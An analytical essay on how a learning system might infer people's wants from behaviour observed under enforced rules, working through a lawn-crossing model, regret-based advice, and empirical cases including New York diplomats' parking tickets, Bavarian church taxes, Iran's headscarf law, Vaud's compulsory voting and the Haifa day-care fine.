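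Lemma 5.2 concerns acts that are forbidden in both environments, so it doesn't directly cover a repealed rule. But its proof attaches a positive cost to the act, which a hard constraint treats as a ban, and that cost stays in the learner's model after repeal unless somebody removes it. The failure in Theorem 5.3 can even help after repeal, since a penalty that is too easily outweighed may let the learner predict, by luck, that people will now cross. Yue and colleagues also bound how far an ICRL agent can fall short of the best achievable result in a new environment, but their theorem assumes the true constraints are the same in both environments, which excludes repeal.

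The learner could delete the constraint or correction when the ban ends. It would then forecast behaviour from *r* alone, the reward that someone supplied at the beginning. The forecast would be 88% if that person had said crossing was worth 2, and 50% if they had said 0. The years of observation would not affect either figure, because the learner used them only to estimate the part it deleted. If some of the correction reflected a dislike of wet grass, the learner would also delete that dislike along with the effect of the fine.

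### Choosing while several explanations still fit

A learner that has to advise on repeal can do so without choosing one explanation. It can keep every explanation that fits, work out what each implies for the decision, and look for advice that does reasonably well under all of them.

Sometimes the same advice is best under every explanation. If opening the lawn cost nothing and only the walkers' interests mattered, the council should open it, since removing a fine can't make a walker worse off. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that the hard cases are those where the effects that fit the data include both gains and losses.

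Suppose that opening the lawn requires a tougher surface, which costs the equivalent of 50p per walk through the park, whether or not the walker crosses the lawn, and that one unit of noise in the logit model is worth £1. Removing the fine then gives walkers an average gain of log(1 + e^*v*) − log(1 + e^(*v*−*c*)). Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice under a given explanation.

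| Explanation | Walkers' gain per walk | Regret if the lawn opens | Regret if it stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dislike the grass (*v* = −3.89) | £0 | £0.50 | £0 |
| People don't mind either way (*v* = 0) | £0.67 | £0 | £0.17 |
| People want to cross (*v* = 2) | £2.11 | £0 | £1.61 |
| Largest regret | | £0.50 | £1.61 |

A learner that minimises its largest regret recommends opening the lawn. One that uses maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes, recommends keeping it closed, because opening might lose 50p and staying closed can't lose anything compared with today. Both rules are cautious, but the first also counts the gains that could be missed by keeping the lawn closed.

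The advice also depends on how much each mistake matters to the council. In the table, a pound of missed enjoyment has the same weight as a pound wasted on the new surface. If the council counted missed enjoyment at less than about 31% of its value, or if the surface cost more than £1.05 per walk, keeping the lawn closed would minimise the largest regret.

That threshold depends on the assumption that *v* is at most 2, which the record doesn't support. If *v* could be as high as 5, opening the lawn would minimise the largest regret at any cost up to about £2.49. With no upper limit on *v*, the possible regret from keeping the lawn closed is unlimited, so the learner would recommend opening it at any finite cost. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) points out that worst-case methods in IRL have to restrict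 rewards to a bounded set for a similar reason, and that it isn't clear what bias the choice of bounds introduces.

Proponents of this view prefer to average over the explanations, which requires weights that the learner can't get from the record. With equal weights on the three rows, opening the lawn gains 43p per walk on average. If the learner gives the first row a weight of more than about 64% and splits the rest equally, keeping the lawn closed does better.

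Lazzati and Metelli look for weights that don't favour any particular behaviour before the learner has seen any data. They show that equal weight on every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others, so they reshape the set of rewards to give every policy the same weight. They then average the rewards in the set that fit the expert's behaviour, which gives the reward centroid. They prove that acting on it minimises the average loss across those rewards, and that it has a simple formula. In the version that matches the logit model, the reward for an action is, up to scale, the logarithm of how often the expert takes it.

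At the lawn, the formula gives log 0.02, or −3.91, for crossing and log 0.98, or −0.02, for the path. Crossing is therefore worth −3.89 relative to the path, as if people disliked the grass and ignored the warden. A learner that read the centroid as *v* would advise keeping the lawn closed. The method averages over rewards that explain the behaviour without any rule, so it averages *v* − *c*. It allows for extra constraints in the new environment but has no step for removing an old one. Using an even-handed average over net values as an estimate of *v* therefore means treating all compliance as preference.

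If the council has many similar parks, it doesn't have to treat them all alike. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives a formula for dividing cases between two options to minimise the largest regret. With the figures in the table, the council should open about 76% of its lawns. The largest average regret then falls to 38p per walk, whether people turn out to dislike the grass or to want to cross it. The council could also see on the open lawns how many people cross when there is no fine, which the learner could never find out by watching the closed ones.

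## What happened when enforcement really changed

A council could test the effect of enforcement by opening some of its lawns and keeping others closed. Such changes are rare outside parks, but three cases come close. In each, a rule stayed on the books while its enforcement began or weakened: parking rules for diplomats in New York, a church tax in Bavaria, and the compulsory headscarf in Iran. The authorities in New York and Bavaria started with no enforcement and later introduced some, while those in Iran enforced the rule for decades and then eased off. Iran is therefore most like a lawn whose warden retires.

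### Parking tickets that nobody had to pay

New York City can give diplomats' cars parking tickets, but until late 2002 diplomatic immunity prevented it from collecting the fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, United Nations diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. In October 2002 the US State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets.

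Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared unpaid tickets before and after this change for diplomats from 149 countries. Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98% on average. The table gives the number per diplomat per year for six of the countries.

| Country | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
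| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

A learner that began watching in November 2002 would conclude that hardly any diplomat wants to park illegally. If it still ranked the countries by how much their diplomats want to, it would put Italy well above Kuwait, although Kuwait had collected about 17 times as many tickets per diplomat as Italy when tickets cost them nothing. Kuwait's mission of nine later collected about four tickets in three years, too few to infer much about what its diplomats wanted.

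A learner trained on data from the earlier period would have been right about what diplomats did when they faced no penalty. But that data contained no examples of diplomats responding to a sanction, so the learner would have wrongly forecast that they would keep getting tickets as before.

A learner can infer *v* from the period without enforcement, because the log-odds of parking illegally equal *v* when there is no sanction. The learner needs the later period only to find *c*. In Fisman and Miguel's main regression, the average fall in illegal parking is 4.41 on a log scale. If illegal parking is a small share of all parking, that corresponds to an expected sanction of about 4.4 units of noise, slightly more than the 3.89 in the lawn example.

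Some of the fall in unpaid tickets came from diplomats who still parked illegally but started to pay. When Fisman and Miguel also count paid tickets, their estimate implies a fall of about 97%, so most of the change came from diplomats parking illegally less often.

The earlier period also showed how much diplomats differ when no fine stops them. Several missions had no violations, although standard economic models of crime predict frequent violations from everybody in that situation. Fisman and Miguel compared the tickets with an index of corruption in each diplomat's home country, which combines ratings by experts and investors. Allowing for the size of the mission, a country with Norway's score had about 80% fewer tickets than one with Nigeria's. The link holds after allowing for national income. It also holds for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, when diplomats were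 probably not working.

The link is loose, however, with a simple correlation of only 0.18 between the corruption index and tickets per diplomat. Kuwait had the most tickets per diplomat but a lower corruption score than most countries, while Colombia had a fairly high score and no unpaid tickets. After 2002 the index still predicted tickets in about the same proportion across all the countries, so the later record is of some use for comparing large groups. But a learner couldn't use it to work out how often any one country's diplomats would park illegally without the threat to their plates.

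### What immunity did not remove

Immunity removed the city's sanctions, but a foreign ministry could still have punished its own diplomats, or newspapers at home could have embarrassed them. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of both. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, nearly all about the problem in general. Diplomats who collected tickets early in a posting did not leave sooner than others. A former city commissioner told them that missions rarely, if ever, punished anyone for parking tickets.

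Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that this does not settle the matter, because diplomats may have parked legally to avoid trouble at home. This is the same problem as in the lawn example. A ministry whose diplomats always park legally has nobody to punish, whether they fear the ministry or have no wish to park illegally.

Violations also rose the longer diplomats stayed in the city. The proportional rise was fastest among diplomats from countries with little corruption, and almost all of that rise came before enforcement began. They may have doubted their immunity at first, in which case *c* started above zero and then fell. Or *c* may have been zero all along, and they gradually lost the respect for parking rules they had when they arrived in New York.

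In an earlier version of the study, *Cultures of Corruption*, Fisman and Miguel (2006) report that diplomats' parking violations fell by roughly 80% after the attacks of 11 September 2001, more than a year before the city could take anyone's plates. The fall was temporary, and it was particularly sharp for countries with a larger Muslim share of the population. They speculate that diplomats may have feared police harassment or bad publicity for their countries. If so, the perceived sanction rose sharply while the official one stayed at zero, and a learner that took *c* from the official rules would have wrongly inferred that diplomats had suddenly become less interested in parking illegally.

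The parking rules also stayed in place throughout. A Norwegian diplomat with no tickets may have had a good garage, or may have badly wanted the space by the hydrant and left it alone because parking there was against the rules. In the second case, the diplomat, like the rule-keepers in Engel's experiments, might behave quite differently if the city made the space legal.

### A tax with no penalty for evasion

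The Bavarian case avoids several of these weaknesses, because researchers could decide who heard about enforcement and when. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) studied a local tax that Protestant church members in one metropolitan area are legally required to pay. It ranges from €5 to €100 a year, depending on income. Each May the church sends its members a notice, and they work out what they owe and transfer the money. The church is entitled to check their figures against state income tax records, which would expose every evader, but it had never done so.

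Dwenger and colleagues linked the two sets of records to compare what each member paid with what the member owed. About 20% paid what they owed or more, and the church welcomes any extra as a donation. The other 80% paid too little, and most of those paid nothing.

Here the rule requires an act instead of forbidding one, so a learner has to work out who would pay without the threat of a sanction. It could not have learned this only from payments of the separate and much larger church tax that state tax offices collect from church members. Payments of the local tax before the experiment were fairly direct evidence that about one member in five would pay without that threat. But a learner that relied on those local payments would have wrongly expected them to stay the same after the church threatened audits.

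Dwenger and colleagues randomly assigned almost 40,000 people to receive either the usual notice or one of 12 altered versions. Some versions explained the tax more simply. Some stated the chance of an audit. In some of these, the chance was the same for everyone, at up to 50%. In others, it was 50% for people who paid less than a certain amount and zero for those who paid more. Other versions offered recognition or a reward for paying, described how many other members paid, or made a moral appeal. The effects depended on people's past behaviour.

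| Change to the notice | Members who had underpaid | Members who had overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler explanation | Paid more | Little or no change |
| Threat of an audit | Paid more | Little or no change |
| Recognition or reward | Paid even less | Gave even more |
| Moral appeal or news of what others paid | Weak effects | Weak effects |

If Dwenger and colleagues had averaged the responses of everyone, the opposite responses to recognition would have partly cancelled out, and the people who ignored the audit threat would have lowered its measured effect. A learner that saw only this average would have underestimated how strongly the evaders reacted to sanctions. It would also have missed the willing payers, who didn't respond to the threat because they were already paying.

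Because the notices were assigned at random, other changes in members' lives that year also affected the people who got the usual notice, so they can't explain a difference between the groups. Another notice told members outright that the chance of an audit was zero. This changed payments only slightly, so few of the willing payers can have been paying because they wrongly feared an audit. Nobody could run an equivalent check on New York's diplomats.

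Even when members are told the odds of an audit, *c* depends on more than that probability. The audit threat that applied only below a certain payment had a much stronger effect than the one that applied to everyone, even though neither probability went above 50%. This is probably because members could escape the first threat altogether by paying a little more. A learner that gave both letters the same *c* because they mentioned similar odds would misjudge one of them.

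The threat of an audit could also have made people who already paid willingly less willing to do so, an effect economists call crowding out. People who had paid in full had nothing to fear from an audit, so resentment would have been a natural explanation if their payments had fallen. *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (2016), the published version of the study, reports no crowding out. The effect on willing payers was small and statistically insignificant, which is stronger evidence against a large loss of goodwill than against a slight one. This evidence also concerns the response to a letter, and years of audits might have a different effect.

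In Bavaria, a simpler notice led evaders to pay more, so some of them had presumably been put off by the form rather than by the payment, and the 80% overstates how many people object to paying. The 20% also had mixed motives. An unusually large number of members paid what they owed, to the euro. Someone who gives out of affection for the parish has no reason to stop at that figure, so Dwenger and colleagues attribute the cluster to a sense of duty to obey the law. If the church had turned the tax into a request for donations, the dutiful members might have given less, or nothing.

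### Headscarves in Iran

Iran has required all women to cover their hair in public since 1983. The current provision, from 1996, sets a penalty of ten days to two months in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 rials. The maximum fine was worth about $70 at the time (Kahalzadeh 2024, *The Islamic Republic of Iran's Chastity and Hijab Law*). Inflation has since reduced it to about 17 Canadian dollars (Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, *Iran*). The fine was therefore a small part of *c*. Most of *c* was the prospect of an encounter with the morality police, who could detain women on the street.

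Until September 2022, it was very unusual to see a woman in Iran without a headscarf, a source in the country told Landinfo, Norway's country-of-origin information centre, for its report *Hijabpåbudet* (2025). A learner that ignored the law would have concluded that Iranian women like to cover their hair and predicted that nearly all of them would continue without patrols. A learner that attributed the covering entirely to fear would have predicted that nearly all of them would stop.

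Women did vary in how they wore the scarf. In 2017 the government estimated that over 70% of them fell short of the official definition of proper covering, and Kahalzadeh cites this estimate as a sign of weakening support. But a scarf pushed back to show some hair is ambiguous too, because the wearer may be going as far as she dares or wearing it the way she likes.

In September 2022, Mahsa Amini died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf, and her death set off mass protests. Security forces crushed them, but many women stopped covering their hair. Enforcement then weakened unevenly. Patrols became less visible, returned in July 2023, and intensified during a campaign in April 2024 that faded within months. In December 2024 the Supreme National Security Council halted a new law that would have imposed much heavier fines. Enforcement eased again in 2026, during and after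 the war with the United States and Israel that began in February.

The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the patrols had largely vanished from everyday life in Tehran by the summer of 2026, although the law had not changed. Some women on the city's main shopping street wore headscarves by choice and many wore none. In September 2026 an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *Iran hesitant to enforce mandatory headscarf law*, described women with uncovered hair passing through security checkpoints without comment from the guards. One had recently gone without a scarf to a government office, where officials had normally been strict.

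Both of the learner's simple forecasts were wrong. The old record combined women who wanted to cover with women who didn't, with no way to tell them apart. Iran International quoted one woman, who has since emigrated to Canada, as saying that she had always tried to follow the rules but did not believe in the headscarf. A learner that takes compliance as preference would have counted each of her years at school and university as further evidence that she believed in it.

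The share of women who go uncovered is much less clear. The reports from the summer of 2026 describe street scenes but give no percentages. The nearest thing to a figure comes from a visitor to Isfahan in early 2025, who told Landinfo that about 40% of the women seemed to be uncovered, about 20% wore a headscarf, and about 40% wore a chador, the full-length cloak. Another source put the uncovered share as low as 10% in some small conservative villages. These are impressions, and Landinfo knew of no statistical survey of which women go uncovered. News reports are also biased, because photographers and reporters spend more time in the cafés of north Tehran than in villages.

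### Why the uncovered share is not the share who want to uncover

Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because women who still cover their hair may have reasons other than wanting to. Enforcement has shifted as well as eased. According to police figures cited by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, in two months of 2023 the authorities sent almost a million text messages about women travelling in cars without headscarves and recorded 108,211 offences by businesses. In April 2026 a café owner in Tehran told the news agency AFP that the authorities had fined her café and closed it several times, according to NDTV's *As Some Hijabs Come Off In Iran, Restrictions Still In Place*. A customer who puts on a scarf there may be doing it to protect the owner from another penalty. In that case the state still influences her choice, even though she faces little danger herself.

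The expected sanction also varies by place and person. In Mashhad, one of the country's most conservative cities, a resident told RFE/RL that nobody in the streets and cafés cared what women wore, but that officers around the main shrine still told visitors to cover their hair. Singers and other public figures run much greater risks than most women. Earlier in 2026 a court sentenced one singer to 74 lashes for performing without a headscarf. Women can also face disapproval from relatives, which doesn't end when the patrols stop.

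Other women may uncover for reasons that would disappear if the law were repealed. Sedigheh Vasmaghi, a scholar of Islamic jurisprudence, wore a headscarf for decades and took it off in 2023, after the deaths of Amini and other women. She opposed compulsory veiling, not veiling itself, according to MERIP's *Women and Politics in Post-Jina Iran* (2025). She told the Associated Press that women who go without the scarf are in a way practising civil disobedience.

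The notation used so far has no term for this motive. If *v* is the value a woman places on going uncovered itself and *d* is the value she places on defying the rule, she chooses according to *v* + *d* − *c*. A woman with *v* = −1 and *d* = 3, in units of noise, who faces no sanction goes uncovered 88% of the time while the law stands. If parliament repealed it, she would have nothing left to defy and would go uncovered 27% of the time. A learner that inferred *v* directly from her behaviour under the unenforced law would get its sign wrong.

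Even if the 40% figure for Isfahan were exact, it would not be a reliable minimum or maximum for the share of women who would rather go uncovered. Fear, family pressure and fines on café owners lower the visible share, and protest raises it. The weather also changes it, even when opinions of the law stay the same. Landinfo's source noted that more women cover their heads in winter and expected the uncovered share to rise in the spring.

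Comparisons within a single day avoid some of these problems. The Iran International report mentions schoolgirls in north Tehran who took off their headscarves as soon as classes ended. Their tastes can hardly have changed between the classroom and the street, so the change in what they wore must come from their surroundings, mostly the school's rules. A woman told RFE/RL that an employee at a government finance office asked her to wear a scarf until she was past the entrance, and said she could remove it when she left. A learner that saw her only in the doorway would have learned nothing about what she likes to wear. These anecdotes identify individual women who cover because someone makes them, but only women who uncover at some point in the day. They cannot show whether a woman who stays covered everywhere does so because she has to or because she wants to.

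### Enforcers choose the moment

In Iran, what people wanted and how strictly the rule was enforced did not change independently. In official surveys that Kahalzadeh cites, support for the compulsory headscarf fell from at least 50% before 2000 to 23% by 2016, years before the patrols thinned out. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Roya Boroumand, who directs a human rights centre in the United States, attributed the easing to pressure from below rather than "a reform granted from above". Officials give a similar account. President Masoud Pezeshkian warned that enforcing the new law would provoke unrest, and in September 2026 a senior politician said that wartime conditions prevented the authorities from acting on headscarves as they should.

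Women's behaviour also affected enforcement and social attitudes. As more women went uncovered, officers were less likely to stop any one of them, and the sight became more ordinary. Annahar's *Iran's quiet revolution* describes traditional groups that once championed the rule becoming less sensitive about it. That lowers the social part of *c* for everyone and may change what some women want.

When authorities ease enforcement because *v* has risen, a learner that uses the formulas for two enforcement regimes overestimates today's *v*, as it did in the dry summer at the lawn. If the authorities stop enforcing the rule completely, the learner estimates today's *v* correctly, but it still overestimates the old sanction and therefore how many people had wanted to break the rule all along.

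Weather can push an estimate in either direction, so a learner with records from a hundred parks could hope that such errors would average out. Errors from the timing of reform may not average out, because authorities may tend to relax a rule when more people want to break it. If so, the errors all push the estimate up, and pooling a hundred relaxations makes the learner more confident in a figure that is still too high. To correct for this, the learner would need to know why each authority acted when it did, but governments seldom explain themselves candidly. RFE/RL notes that Iranian officials have not commented on the easing in 2026.

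The two cleaner cases avoided this problem because of unusual circumstances. In New York, an international convention on diplomats' immunity had prevented enforcement for reasons unrelated to parking. In Bavaria, the church had never used its enforcement powers, and it let researchers threaten a random selection of its members with audits. The church also stood to gain, since full payment could have raised the local tax from about 9% of parish revenue to as much as 33%. A government that believes in its rule has much less to gain from suspending it for a random half of the population.

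## Whether wants stay fixed when enforcement changes

If a government suspended a rule for a random half of its population, the timing of the reform would no longer distort the comparison. But every method that compares enforcement regimes would still need the invariance assumption, that *v* stays the same. Random assignment can't guarantee this, because the rule may change what people want. Years of enforcement can weaken the wish to do the forbidden thing. A fine can replace a moral reason for not doing it. People may also treat a new rule or a repeal as information about what others think.

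### Wants that wear down under a rule

In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can have. In the same way, walkers who pass a fence every day might come to believe that the grass behind it is always muddy.

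*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of internalisation that needs no such self-deception. In this theory, people choose by completing patterns from memory, as if they were asking what a person like them does in a situation like this. Someone whose friends keep encouraging a vegetarian diet may start to think "I am a vegetarian". With more repetition the thought becomes unnecessary, and the person prefers vegetables even when meat is on sale. Similarly, people may at first obey a new law only when an enforcer might be near, but after enough repetition they may obey it when alone as well. The theory explains how internalisation could happen but doesn't give a rate.

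To see how such a process would affect the learner's estimates, suppose that walkers start with *v* = 0, the expected sanction stays at 3.89, and each year under the warden lowers *v* by 0.2.

| Years under the warden | *v* | Crossing with the fine | Crossing if the fine ended that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | −1 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 10 | −2 | 0.3% | 12% |

If the council lifts the rule after ten years, 12% of walkers cross and the learner correctly infers that *v*, the want at that date, is −2. Without the rule, walkers in this model would have formed a different want, and half of them would have crossed.

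Halving the fine in the tenth year would also give an estimate of −2 for *v*, if the learner compares it with the full fine in the same year. A learner that used a record from the first year instead would estimate *v* at −4 and the expected sanction as slightly negative. An expected sanction cannot be negative, so that result at least shows that an assumption has failed.

The learner might notice the drift earlier, because crossings under the fine fall from 2% to 0.3% over the decade. But crossings would fall by the same amount if *v* stayed at 0 and walkers became more afraid of the warden, with *c* rising from 3.89 to 5.89. In that case, half of the walkers would cross after repeal.

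The rate of 0.2 a year is invented, and in one well-documented case the real rate seems to have been close to zero. From 1925 to 1948 the Swiss canton of Vaud fined citizens who did not vote in federal referendums. The fine was two francs, more than an ordinary worker earned in an hour, and the police collected it at people's homes. Lawmakers hoped the fine would foster civic virtue. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid report in *Compulsory Voting, Habit Formation, and Political Participation* that turnout averaged 46% before the law, 84% while it was in force and 35% afterwards.

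Turnout also changed in cantons without compulsory voting, so Bechtel and colleagues compared Vaud with a weighted average of other cantons where turnout had followed a similar course before 1925. Compulsory voting raised turnout by about 30 percentage points relative to this average, and the difference disappeared as soon as the law ended. Gäbler, Potrafke and Rösel found the same pattern in Austria, where some states made voting compulsory for a time. Turnout rose by 3.4 percentage points and returned to its earlier level after the states abolished the requirement.

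These results count against the idea that people will come to want what any rule requires if the authorities enforce it for long enough. They are weaker evidence about rules that apply every day, because Vaud held only two or three referendums a year and the mechanism that Leibo and colleagues propose depends on repetition.

### A fine in place of a moral reason

Crowding out has the opposite effect, since a sanction can make people more willing to do what it penalises. The best-known example comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock and a teacher had to stay behind if any came late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for four weeks and then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who were more than ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, at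 a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17 the centres cancelled the fine without explaining why. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week.

| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

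Late pick-ups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Parents were then late more than twice as often as in the first four weeks, although they faced no penalty in either period. A learner that began watching in week 5 would have missed this change. It would have seen lateness rise a little when the fine ended, inferred that the fine had been a weak deterrent, and taken 18.7 as the number of late pick-ups that parents want when they face no penalty.

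Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and parents kept treating it as a service when the price fell to zero. The other involves no change in wants. The contract did not mention what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine showed them that the centre's response was mild, and they remembered this after the fine was removed.

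The learner's equations cannot separate these accounts. Let *w* be what lateness is worth to a parent who feels no guilt and fears no penalty, *f* the cost of the fine, and *g* the guilt that the fine permanently removed. The log-odds of being late are then *w* − *g* before the fine, *w* − *f* during it and *w* afterwards. If parents collect every child five days a week, the figures in the table correspond to log-odds of about −3.00, −2.23 and −2.08, which makes *f* about 0.15 and *g* about 0.92. The equations and the answers are the same if *g* is instead the fear of losing the place. If the fine removed guilt, it changed *v* and the invariance assumption failed, but if it removed fear, it changed only *c*. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that they cannot refute either explanation with their data.

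A laboratory study gives some support to the first. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine, while others had to pay the partner either a low fine or one in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups because two effects cancelled out. The fines made people who cared about others less likely to do the task and more selfish people more likely to do it. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that nobody could see it as compensation for the partner, the people who cared about others complied more.

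Fines don't always backfire, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough one would have made parents punctual. But their result suggests that an experiment on the lawn could mislead the learner. If a council introduced a fine for a few months and then withdrew it, more people might cross than if it had never tried, and the learner would mistake the extra crossings for a desire that had been there all along. Internalisation leaves people wanting to cross less after repeal than they would have without the rule, while lasting crowding out of this kind leaves them wanting to cross more. A learner that doesn't know which has happened can't tell whether to raise or lower its estimate.

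### News about what others think

Leibo and colleagues argue that a sanction often matters most to people who only hear about it. When neighbours gossip about a walker the warden fined, they learn that crossing the grass is improper and may become less inclined to do it. If the council then halves the fine, the neighbours may conclude that crossing is less improper than they had thought.

Suppose this raises *v* from 0 to 0.5. Then 19% of walkers cross under the smaller fine instead of 12.5%, and the formulas for two regimes give a *v* of 1. The error is the same as in the dry summer, but a second park with an unchanged fine would not reveal it, because the news concerned only the first park.

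To observe this kind of effect on its own, a researcher has to change what people know about a rule without changing the penalty. *Do Norms on Contribution Behavior Affect Intrinsic Motivation?* (Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke, 2016) does this with a levy that the Catholic Church collects in an urban area of Bavaria. The levy is legally a tax of up to €15 a year, but for decades the church had asked for it as a gift. The church doesn't know its members' incomes and does nothing to those who don't pay. About 9% of members usually gave something, and in 2012 the average gift was almost €34, more than twice the most that anyone owed.

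In 2013 nearly 40,000 church members received one of four letters. The first was the usual request for a gift, and the second also asked for a gift but mentioned €15. The third explained that the levy was a compulsory tax. The fourth explained that it was legally a tax, but that the church chose to treat it as a voluntary contribution. Payments over the previous eight years measured each member's motivation, because people had paid only out of their own inclination.

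Members who had given regularly did not react to the news. Those who had given in only one year out of eight were 19% less likely to pay after the "voluntary tax" letter than after the letter that asked for a €15 gift. The "compulsory tax" letter had no clear effect on these occasional givers, perhaps because a sense of obligation made up for the lost goodwill. However, the difference between the two tax letters was uncertain. Among people who had never given, the compulsory letter raised the share who paid by 0.6 percentage points, or about a quarter. Averaged over everyone, the effects were small and statistically insignificant.

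The expected sanction was zero under every letter, so a learner comparing the letters would have had to attribute any change to *v* or to a sense of duty. The next year the church sent all three experimental groups the gift request. The effect faded, but occasional givers who had received the "voluntary tax" letter were still more likely to be giving less than in 2012. Evidently, a tax notice can discourage giving even when nobody enforces the tax. By contrast, the threat of audits hardly affected willing payers of the Protestant tax, which their church had always described as compulsory.

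The occasional givers reacted most, which fits a wider pattern. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research on how making a choice can change later preferences, and reports that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. People with such preferences also matter most when forecasting the effect of repeal, because a rise of 0.5 in *v* increases crossing from 50% to 62% among walkers who start at 0, but only from about 2% to 3% among those who start at −4.

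### Which want should count

Suppose the council asks whether to open the lawn after ten years of the drift in the model. The learner could set *v* to −2, the value walkers now place on crossing, or to 0, the value they would have placed on it without the warden. The choice can reverse the learner's advice. In the earlier example, opening the lawn required a surface that cost 50p per walk. Walkers gain an average of 67p from the end of the fine if *v* = 0, so the lawn should open, but only 12p if *v* = −2, so it should stay closed.

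People who favour −2 can point out that the walkers with *v* = 0 no longer exist. Today's walkers dislike the grass, and that dislike may be as much their own as any other taste. Leibo and colleagues attribute the vast majority of behaviour to social causes, and hold that people come to prefer folk or dance music mostly through exposure and the preferences of those around them. If a learner disregarded every want with a social origin, it would have little left to serve. Disregarding only the wants that sanctions produced would also be hard to defend, since many adults don't want to hit people who annoy them partly because someone punished them for it when they were children. *Constructive Alignment* notes that Aristotle thought moral education should shape desire through habit.

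A learner that served the walkers' lost desire may also be paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist what users say they want for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. The learner would be overruling the walkers based on what they would have wanted in a life they never led. It would also have to choose which life to consider, because without the warden, a fashion for picnics might have raised *v* above 0, or a complaining gardener might have lowered it.

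Elster gives the best reason for not relying on −2. For a utilitarian who counts only the satisfaction of wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. The same circularity arises with the lawn. If the council asks in the first year of the drift, a learner that uses present wants will recommend opening it. After about two years, the walkers' gain falls below 50p and the learner will recommend keeping the lawn closed, although nothing has happened except that the fine has stayed in force. A council that wanted to keep the ban could therefore get that recommendation by waiting.

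*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises a similar objection to AI systems that shape the preferences they then satisfy. It argues that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes from an informed commitment that a person endorses on reflection and can revise. If a learner's advice helps keep the lawn closed, and the closure lowers *v* further, the learner helps produce the wants it will measure next year.

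Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, suggests that a preference is less than fully one's own when it results from covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains it. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised that he thought so only because they were out of reach. By contrast, a walker who knows that the lawn is off limits and deliberately learns to enjoy the gravel is planning their own character, which Elster and Colburn both regard as compatible with autonomy. This walker and one whose preference was covertly influenced might both have a *v* of −2, and their behaviour would look the same.

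Asking people whether they endorse a preference when they think about it may not show whether the preference is their own, because the rule may have shaped the standards they use to judge their wants as well as the wants themselves. Colburn recounts a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman in which a woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. Her reluctance may well be more her own than her wish to be rid of it.

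Elster's argument is strongest against using the present want as evidence that the ban does little harm. It gives a robot guide no reason to lead a walker across the lawn if that walker now dislikes grass. So a learner can reasonably use −2 to forecast next month's crossings or to plan a route for today's walkers. But if it reports −2 to a council deciding whether the ban was justified, it should add that the figure comes from people who have lived with the ban for ten years.

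### Slow unlearning or a settled taste

When the fine ends and 12% of walkers cross, the learner still doesn't know whether the others never wanted to cross the grass or lost the wish to while the warden was there. Counting again later would help. If *v* recovers by 0.2 a year, the share who cross will rise to 14% after one year, 17% after two, 27% after five and 50% after ten. If people have a settled dislike of grass, the share will stay at 12%. With 1,000 walkers in each count, chance could easily explain the difference after one year, but not the difference after two.

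Repeated measurement in Vaud showed that turnout fell at once. This is fairly clear evidence that the law had not created a habit that citizens slowly lost, because turnout would then have declined over several referendums.

A gradual rise on the lawn would be harder to interpret. News of the repeal may spread slowly, in which case *c* is falling while *v* stays the same. People may also start to cross because they see others doing it, acquiring a new want instead of recovering an old one. The learner can avoid the first problem by counting only walkers who knew about the repeal from the start. A share that stays at 12% is also ambiguous, because people may never lose a taste they acquired under the warden.

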